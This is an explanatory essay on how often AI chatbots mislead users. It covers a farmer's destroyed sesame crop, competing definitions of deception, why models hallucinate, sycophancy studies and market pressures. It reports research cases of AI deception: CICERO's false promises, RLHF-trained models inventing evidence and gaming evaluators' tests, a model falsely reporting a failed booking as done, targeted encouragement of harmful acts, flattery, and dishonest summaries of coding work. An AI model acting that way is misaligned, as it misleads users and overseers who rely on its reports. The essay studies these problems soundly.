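# How likely AI is to deceive its users, and what limits it

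## What counts as an AI deceiving a user, and what is disputed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to write fluent replies from a vast amount of text. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about health, money, study and work. Some of the answers are false, and people believe some of those. Researchers disagree about how far chatbots can mislead people, and they define deception in different ways.

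In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou in eastern China, asked a chatbot how to clear weeds and insects from his sesame. It gave him a complete plan for spraying two herbicides and two insecticides by drone, and Wu followed it. By the next day his seedlings were dying along with the weeds. Farmers use one of the herbicides, fomesafen, on soybean, but it kills broadleaf plants such as sesame, and spraying a whole sesame field with it destroys the crop. Wu lost ten hectares, at an estimated cost of 150,000 yuan (just over 20,000 US dollars), according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026).

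In a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), Wu recalled half doubting the chatbot when he began using it more than a year earlier. Its advice on when to spray and fertilise turned out well, and in time he simply followed it. He also said that one word of caution would have saved the crop. The chat had small print at the top saying that answers might be wrong and needed verifying, but Wu had never noticed it. A web search or a call to an agricultural technician would have caught the mistake, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*. The company's customer service replied that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. The product's name is still not public, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*.

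### Where the false answers come from

Wu most likely lost his sesame because of an honest error, since nobody seems to have wanted him to lose it. A fluent statement from a model that has no basis in fact or in its sources is usually called a hallucination. Models make such errors even when arguing for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for assigned answers to questions of physics, logic, probability and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size. While defending the correct answer, the chatbot repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving it as about 0.15 mm on the shrunken Earth instead of about 0.04 mm.

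Training can also favour particular falsehoods without anyone choosing them. Language models imitate human writing, so they repeat common human mistakes, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. That example comes from *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems learned to mislead. The survey also covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate. Another of its cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta meant CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it played with. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea against any such invasion. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

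Whoever deploys a model can instruct it to mislead users. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues told chatbots to defend either a right or a wrong answer. Chatbots defending a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% for those defending a right one. Outside the laboratory, this could most obviously happen with shopping and customer-service assistants that steer people toward particular products.

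In other cases, a person does the deceiving and the AI only produces the material, such as propaganda, scam messages or a fake video. The victim may never have used a chatbot.

### Three definitions

Lying is traditionally defined as saying something you believe is false so that the listener will believe it. Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute stays close to this definition in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), which defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". Both definitions are hard to apply because researchers have no agreed way to determine what a language model believes or intends, or whether it does either.

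Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, avoid this problem by looking at how a statement came to be chosen. They define a lie as a false statement that strong selection has favoured because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure toward truth. Their test is to imagine many slightly different worlds, in which the facts vary and so does what would benefit the speaker. If the statement changes closely with the benefit but hardly at all with the facts, it is a lie. For example, a sales assistant might call every laptop quiet because customers who read that tend to buy. When the laptop is noisy, the assistant is lying on this definition, even if nothing inside the model resembles a wish to deceive. Wu's chatbot probably was not lying, since nobody benefited from the crop dying.

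This definition leaves the listener out, and a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. That suited Evans and colleagues, who were designing rules for AI developers and thought a statement easier to judge than its consequences. For the rules themselves they proposed a wider target, the "negligent falsehood": a statement that an AI system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Wu's herbicide plan may well qualify. When he went back and asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, its answer named fomesafen, which suggests that the information was within reach all along. (A dead field is a strong hint, though.)

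Park and colleagues include the effect on the listener in their definition: an AI system deceives when it systematically leads people into false beliefs as a means to something other than the truth. Wu's case falls outside this definition because one bad herbicide is not a pattern and a stray error is not a means to anything. Deepfakes also fall outside, because a person does the deceiving, but CICERO qualifies. Park and colleagues answer the objection that deception requires an intention by saying that their definition does not strictly need one, and that so many examples can hardly all be coincidence. This reply works well for CICERO, whose false promises helped it win, but is weaker for the knuckle-cracking myth. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text is pursuing an outcome only in a thin sense, so its behavior is hard to distinguish from honest error. *AI Deception* (2025),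 a later survey with the same main title, is stricter and also requires the person to act in a way that benefits the system.

The media scholar Simone Natale (2021), in *E se l’inganno è banale?*, proposed the term "banal deception" for ordinary situations in which media draw on people's perception and psychology to achieve particular effects. Natale's examples include the humanised voices of Alexa and Siri, which prompt people to treat the device socially even if they don't mistake it for a person. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), who surveyed ChatGPT users on the subject, extend the idea to false and misleading answers in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*. On their account, the AI needs no motive. People take what they hear as true until something seems suspicious, and a smooth conversation gives them little reason to doubt it. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the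 "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, add that users take part in their own deception by filling gaps with social expectations, and that the same friendly cues both help and mislead them.

Wu's case fits this description better than either of the others. He got a tidy, complete herbicide plan from the same source that had given him good advice for a year. But the concept is very broad. If ease of use and a pleasant manner are deceptive in themselves, nearly every well-made chatbot constantly deceives people, even when its answers are true, and calling something deceptive no longer distinguishes the herbicide plan from the sound advice that came before it.

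Deception here means causing a user to hold a false belief through an AI system's output. This definition counts effects on belief because the aim is to work out how often people are misled. Wu's field would also have died if a malicious developer had inserted the advice. Users mostly cannot tell malice from error. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues were unsure whether a chatbot's false claims came from malicious instructions or good-faith error, even when they had learned to rely on it less. This definition includes innocent mistakes, which many people would not call deception.

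Intent should be mentioned separately where it matters. A falsehood that someone chose because it is convincing will probably fool more people than a random error. Intent also affects blame. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer or deployer responsible for a negligent falsehood, but would probably excuse both if misleading source material had caused the error. In Wu's case, the company came close to that defence when it cited public information on the internet.

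### Trust, reliance and the arithmetic of false beliefs

Suppose a grower asks a chatbot twenty questions over a season and gets eighteen right answers. Her trust is how reliable she thinks the chatbot is, and her reliance is what she does with its answers, such as spraying what it recommends. Calibration is how well her trust matches the chatbot's actual record, so she is badly calibrated if she thinks it never errs. If a bad answer leads her to give all its answers less weight, including the eighteen right ones, she is discounting. Discernment is rejecting the bad advice and keeping the rest, as she might do with a recommendation to spray fomesafen on sesame if she knows that sesame is a broadleaf plant and that fomesafen kills those.

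People can show one of these without the others. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, students had little trust in a consistently wrong chatbot, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still relied on its advice for 61% of the final questions. In two other experiments, participants who never learned the correct answers showed some discernment, resisting false claims somewhat more than true ones. Yet on the last question they did not discount the advice of a chatbot that had been wrong every time, relying on it as much as others relied on one that had been right every time.

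A simple product shows where each of these things enters:

false beliefs = claims read × share that are false × chance that the reader accepts a false claim

Someone who reads 1,000 claims, 5% of them false, meets 50 false ones. If the reader accepts 80% of those, the result is 40 false beliefs. (The 5% is only for illustration, since real error rates depend on the model and the question.)

Suppose the same reader also accepts 80% of the 950 true claims, which gives them 760 true beliefs. Discounting that halves their acceptance of all claims removes 20 false beliefs and 380 true ones. Discernment that halves their acceptance of false claims only removes the same 20 false beliefs and no true ones. This is why Evans and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell truths from falsehoods can disbelieve the falsehoods only by disbelieving truths too.

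The quantities in the product also affect one another. GPT-3, the OpenAI model available to Evans and colleagues in 2021, was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. The researchers expected later systems to make fewer accidental mistakes and so to win more trust. Greater accuracy therefore does not by itself reduce the number of false beliefs. If the share of false claims halves to 2.5%, but the reader trusts the model more and reads 2,000 claims instead of 1,000, the reader still ends up with 40 false beliefs.

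This arithmetic treats all false beliefs alike, although one of Wu's caused him to lose a harvest. It also misses statements that are true but misleading. Those may be a small part of the problem, at least when no false statements accompany them. Jones and colleagues found only 51 of 3,563 conversations that contained misleading statements but no false ones. Their coders agreed poorly on what counted as misleading, so the figure is rough.

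### The two positions

One side expects people to believe chatbots less if falsehoods become common. In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay of December 2025, Stafford argues that chatbots persuade mainly by offering facts and arguments, which works because people give them the benefit of the doubt. If models sacrifice accuracy for persuasion, Stafford expects people to learn not to trust them and the models to become less persuasive. Authors have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, Stafford notes, without gaining the power to persuade anyone of anything, though the essay mentions the religious wars of the 17th century as a reason not to dismiss the risks. Jones and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier for a related view, that people may be good at judging how competent and helpful an adviser is. If so, experiments in which people use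 a chatbot only once will exaggerate the danger, because participants have no chance to learn whether to trust it.

The other side expects people to go on relying on chatbots that mislead them. Jones and colleagues conclude from their results that trust in chatbots starts high, and that users rely on them less only after getting ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the conversation about whether an answer was right. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more the more conversational it is, even when its information is "ridiculously wrong". Gausen, drawing on studies with almost 100,000 participants, says AI already influences people. Others on this side argue that a tool that is usually right is convenient enough to be worth using,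 and that readers of many texts cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether users find out. Wu found out overnight, when he saw the field. But over the previous year he had learned from experience to stop doubting, and the first side says people do learn from experience.

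## Why AI systems give false answers, and how often

Users can learn to doubt a chatbot only if they notice it making mistakes often enough. How often it is wrong, and about what, depends on how developers build it. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and satisfy the people who rate its answers. Either stage can unintentionally cause the model to state falsehoods.

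### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts from a task that is easier than writing, which is telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. A language model assigns a probability to every statement it could write, so it can also sort the pile: call a statement true if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of plausible errors. Now consider an error that the model mistakes for a true statement. The model must give it a probability above that threshold, which means that it will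 sometimes write it. Adding up all such cases gives a lower limit on how often the model writes falsehoods:

false statements ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (true statements ÷ plausible errors) − probability gap

The first two quantities are rates. The 2 appears because errors make up half of the pile. The subtracted terms allow for true statements that the model ranks too low. The probability gap is the difference between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies of the statements it ranks as likely. Both terms are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and because Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to close the probability gap.

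Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. A text that mentions many birthdays only once has probably left out many others, and statisticians have long used this kind of inference to estimate how much of a collection they have not seen. The resulting rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Real text also contains errors, and models copy some of them, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

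Other mistakes occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters is hard for language models because they process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but a model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if the date was not in its training data.

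A proof also shows that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes this as a reason to manage the problem instead of trying to eliminate it. The proof matters less in practice than it may seem to. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would never say anything false. That model would not be useful, because users need one that gives this reply when its answer would probably be wrong and answers otherwise. Larger models could often do this, since their confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

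### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Guessing never lowers its score, however small the chance of being right. If two models can answer the same questions correctly, and one answers "I don't know" to the rest while the other guesses, the one that guesses scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score such a reply below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

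"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in each question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is 30% sure would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points, by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point, so it should answer. Letting models search the web reduces hallucinations, but on benchmarks without such penalties, guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search finds nothing.

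The arithmetic is indisputable, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that changes the scoring and counts the hallucinations. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could train one and accept a lower score, so the argument holds only if developers care a good deal about their leaderboard rankings, as they seem to.

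### Learning from approval

Post-training also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high predicted ratings. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and similar methods with making chatbots repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which many raters can presumably recognise.

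When raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, they rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their ratings may score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know", according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with two small models. One read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelancers judged the passage answers, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs. They evaluated work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for judging correctly. They had three minutes for each passage question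 and ten for each program.

| Task, and what training rewarded | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: predicted judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages: predicted preferences between chatbots in general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
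| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The accuracy of the answers hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how persuasive the wrong answers were before and after. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than random guessing.

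After training, the passage model cherry-picked or invented evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed whatever tests the evaluators thought of. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

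The percentages don't apply to current chatbots, which are far more capable, or to evaluators with more time. Wen and colleagues also designed the programming reward to imitate a hurried checker. They rewarded the model for passing two simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 per program on average. But the mechanism requires only that raters miss some errors, and they probably miss more as the questions get harder.

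Ordinary users probably check answers less than paid evaluators do, and developers can collect their ratings for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it mentioned the error. With training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether New York was worth visiting in that weather.

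In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

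Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and the descriptions of the vulnerable 2% implied that they were gullible. The booking result depends less on how the users were simulated, because even a sceptical user can't see a hidden error message.

A milder case became public in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

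### How common flattery is, and whether users like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, for a broad kind of sycophancy in which the model approves of the user's conduct and not just of a factual claim. The test messages were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to one's own work.

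Cheng and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts in the study. On ordinary advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more, in the paper's wording.

The summary figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans, seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models' rate on ordinary advice would be about 87%. The rates for ordinary advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's action. The median model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so endorsing 47% of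 those means endorsing roughly one in ten of the whole set. That may understate how often users think the model approves, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. The flattering reply raised their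 sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

This counts as deception only if the resulting belief is false. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so that experiment shows only that people became surer of themselves with the flattering chatbot than with the other one. The imagined disputes come closer to showing deception, if one accepts the Reddit users' judgment of who was right. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Still, participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests many did not notice the flattery.

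### Error rates in late 2026

No single figure gives the error rate of chatbots, because the rate depends on the questions asked and on which of them are counted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported its tests of the model in a document called a system card. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of that card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual test wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If it got the rest right, wrong answers made up 12% of all the questions, 18% of the questions it did not get right, and 27% of the answers it gave. A user who wants to know how often the model's answers are false needs the 27% figure. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the same model got 70.2% right.

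A benchmark from late 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), scores models much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It tests factual recall in many fields and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67% of all questions, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, which means it declined almost every question it could not answer correctly. Because the model is so small, there were presumably many such questions.

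A model that knows more is not necessarily better at admitting what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, ranked first for accuracy in June 2026 but 15th for avoiding hallucination. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a deployer instructed it to, provided it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

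Other measures have improved a lot. Anthropic described hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports results from a test of whether models summarise their own coding work honestly. In that test, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet models are cheaper and less capable than Fable models, so the gap reflects model size as well as progress over time.

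The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because some are mistakes of judgment that a user can't catch by looking up a fact. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the model that underlies Fable 5.2, on scientific work, it found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were.

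Most everyday questions lack the clear answers that benchmark questions have. For their 2025 audit *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of the answers, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. These percentages count whole answers, and an answer with one wrong detail may contain a dozen correct ones. Developers have since replaced the models that were tested.

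Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classification to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting them. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to do so, and milder cases were more common. That rate is a share of all conversations, and most are about matters such as coding or homework, where such distortion hardly arises. It also counts the potential for distorted beliefs, not confirmed false beliefs. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* notes that if chatbots reinforced the delusions of even a fraction of a percent of users, that would come to millions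 of people.

### Whether competition corrects the problem

Evans and colleagues doubted in 2021 that competition between companies would be enough to make AI truthful. They found it plausible that companies would compete to provide true answers if customers wanted them, and that customers who got used to truthful products would then demand more. But customers have to care strongly about truthfulness and choose products based on it, which they may not do unless society already expects AI to be truthful. Each company also has reason to spend too little on research into truthful systems, because that research helps its competitors too. Some of the benefit of a truthful product goes to people who never bought it, because it makes AI statements in general more trustworthy. And buyers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't detect.

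Evans and colleagues compare this with corruption. Customers would presumably rather deal with honest companies, yet corruption varies greatly between countries, and many have weak norms against it. In both cases, at least one party gains by breaking a fairly clear rule, but the harm to society outweighs that gain.

The comparison to bribery fits some falsehoods better than others. A sales assistant that calls a noisy laptop quiet makes money for its owner, much as a bribe does, but nobody profits when a chatbot gets a birthday wrong. Bribes are also secret, whereas anyone can ask every chatbot the same thousand questions and publish the results, as Artificial Analysis does. A buyer who would never notice a particular error can still look up which model makes fewer of them.

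Competition may therefore reduce factual errors fairly well. The improvements in 2026 are what one would expect if it did, but they don't prove it, since models were becoming more capable anyway. A company can also release a model that is less honest than its predecessors in some respects, as happened with Mythos 5.1. A company's advertising gives some indication of what it thinks buyers compare. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with coding, reasoning and vision, and soon moves on to clearer communication, faster output and a lower price.

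Competition may encourage flattery. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer flattering answers and developers profit from users who come back. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that public embarrassment can work quickly, since OpenAI acted within days once people were sharing absurd examples of the model's praise. But OpenAI also said the update had done well in trials with users before its release, so an update whose flattery was slightly less obvious might have stayed in use.

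The commercial incentive to flatter users is not overwhelming, though. Flattery raised ratings by 9% and intention to return by 13%, which are modest effects, and the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot. Anthropic reduced sycophancy in Sonnet 5 despite any such incentive.

Courts can put pressure on AI companies when customers do not. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also alleged that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. But people bring cases like these only when the harm is serious enough and easy enough to trace to a chatbot. Few will sue over a wrong date in an essay, or because a chatbot persuaded them that they were right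 in a family argument.

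## Why a listener would discount an unreliable source

If competition and lawsuits leave some falsehoods in place, users can still protect themselves by believing less of what a chatbot tells them. Long before chatbots existed, economists and psychologists gave reasons to expect people to discount unreliable sources. A false statement misleads only those who believe it (Eilat and Neeman, 2023), and people stop believing a source they find unreliable, so a source that misleads too often loses its power to mislead. How well this argument works depends mostly on what the listener knows about the source.

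### How far one assertion should move a listener

Suppose half of all laptops are quiet, and a shopper asks a sales chatbot about one of them. The chatbot describes 90% of the quiet laptops as quiet, but also 10% of the noisy ones. Out of 1,000 laptops, it will describe 450 quiet ones and 50 noisy ones as quiet. So when it tells the shopper that a laptop is quiet, the chance that the laptop really is quiet is 450 in 500, or 90%.

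Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any claim S. Let p be the listener's belief in S beforehand, a the chance that the source asserts S when it is true, and b the chance that it asserts S when it is false. Then:

belief after hearing S = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result is 0.9. If the chatbot instead calls 90% of all laptops quiet, noisy or not, then a equals b and the result is p. The shopper is still 50% sure that the laptop is quiet, so she has discounted the chatbot's claim completely. She can do this without knowing the chatbot's motives, as long as she knows it was equally likely to call the laptop quiet either way.

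Listeners therefore discount a source when it is uninformative, which is not quite the same as being false. If a chatbot were always wrong about whether a laptop was quiet, a shopper who knew this could believe the opposite and learn as much as from a perfectly honest chatbot.

A low prior belief p also protects the listener. If the shopper thinks there is only a 5% chance that a battery lasts a week, hearing the claim from the first chatbot raises her belief to 32%, so she still thinks it is probably false.

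None of this helps if she is wrong about b. Suppose she assumes that the chatbot calls 10% of noisy laptops quiet, when it actually calls 60% of them quiet. It then calls 750 of the 1,000 laptops quiet, and 300 of those are noisy. When she hears "quiet", she should be 60% sure that the laptop is quiet, but she is 90% sure.

Across all 1,000 laptops, the shopper who assumes b is 10% overestimates the share that are quiet by 20 points. She is 90% sure that each of the 750 laptops the chatbot calls quiet really is quiet, and 10% sure about each of the other 250, so her average belief is 70%. The true share is 50%. A shopper who knew the true rates would be 60% sure about the 750 and 20% sure about the rest, which averages to 50%, so the whole gap comes from the first shopper's mistake about b.

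With a chatbot, b is hard to know because it varies by subject. For Wu, the sesame farmer, a year of good advice was decent evidence about b for questions of timing. It was much weaker evidence about b for questions of which herbicides sesame can survive, but he seems to have used the same estimate for both.

### When the listener knows the speaker's aims

A listener may be able to judge how reliable a source is from what the source wants. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which an informed sender gives advice that costs nothing to give and that the receiver cannot verify before acting. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the original model, in which both sides know that their interests differ somewhat.

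Suppose a shopping chatbot knows the quality of each laptop on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The chatbot does best when the buyer's estimate is 10 points too high, and does worse the further the estimate is from that target. Exact figures from the chatbot are useless to the buyer, because if the buyer believed them, the chatbot would add 10 to each. If the buyer expected this and subtracted 10, the chatbot would gain by adding 20, and so on.

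Vague claims can still be credible. Suppose the chatbot describes laptops only as "basic" if their quality is below 30 and "good" otherwise. A buyer who knows this estimates 15 on hearing "basic" and 65 on hearing "good". For a laptop of quality 20, the chatbot would like the buyer to think 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the chatbot does better by saying "basic". At a quality of exactly 30, it does equally well with either word, which is why the boundary is there.

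The buyer loses detail, but the estimates are still right on average, since 30% of laptops get an estimate of 15 and 70% get 65, which averages to the true mean of 50. With a bias of 25 points or more, even the two-word code stops working and the buyer learns nothing. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the same main title, explain that in general, the closer the two sides' interests are, the more information can pass between them. They also point out that every such game has an outcome in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, even when both would gain from a more informative exchange.

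A chatbot that invents a birthday gains nothing from any particular date. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) models a source that neither knows nor cares about the truth as an uninformed sender. Philosophers have called such a source more harmful than a liar. But Srivastava and colleagues found that a receiver is sometimes better off not knowing whether the sender is informed, possibly because a wary receiver reacts less strongly to each claim, so an informed sender gains less by exaggerating.

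A listener who forms accurate beliefs may still do what the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses the investigation will use but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

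If the investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly puts the chance that an implicated defendant is guilty at 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

The judge never holds a false belief, so by the definition used here the prosecutor has not deceived her. But the investigation benefits only the prosecutor. If the judge had acquitted everyone without any evidence, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the evidence, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70.

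A shopping chatbot could work this way by choosing which true facts to mention. For instance, it could report fan noise only from a test that most laptops pass. But the model assumes that the chatbot never states falsehoods. In an online forum post, *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn safely from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the bigger challenge is getting the AI to tell the truth.

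Another assumption in both models is that the listener knows the speaker's policy. The judge, for example, sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation. But a chatbot's user usually can't see the operator's instructions, and even the developer may not know what training has taught the chatbot to favour.

### Listeners who take claims literally

Financial analysts with a known interest in selling shares give overoptimistic recommendations, which mislead some investors. In the cheap-talk model, such analysts should deceive nobody on average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains the deception by adding to the model investors who believe whatever the analyst says.

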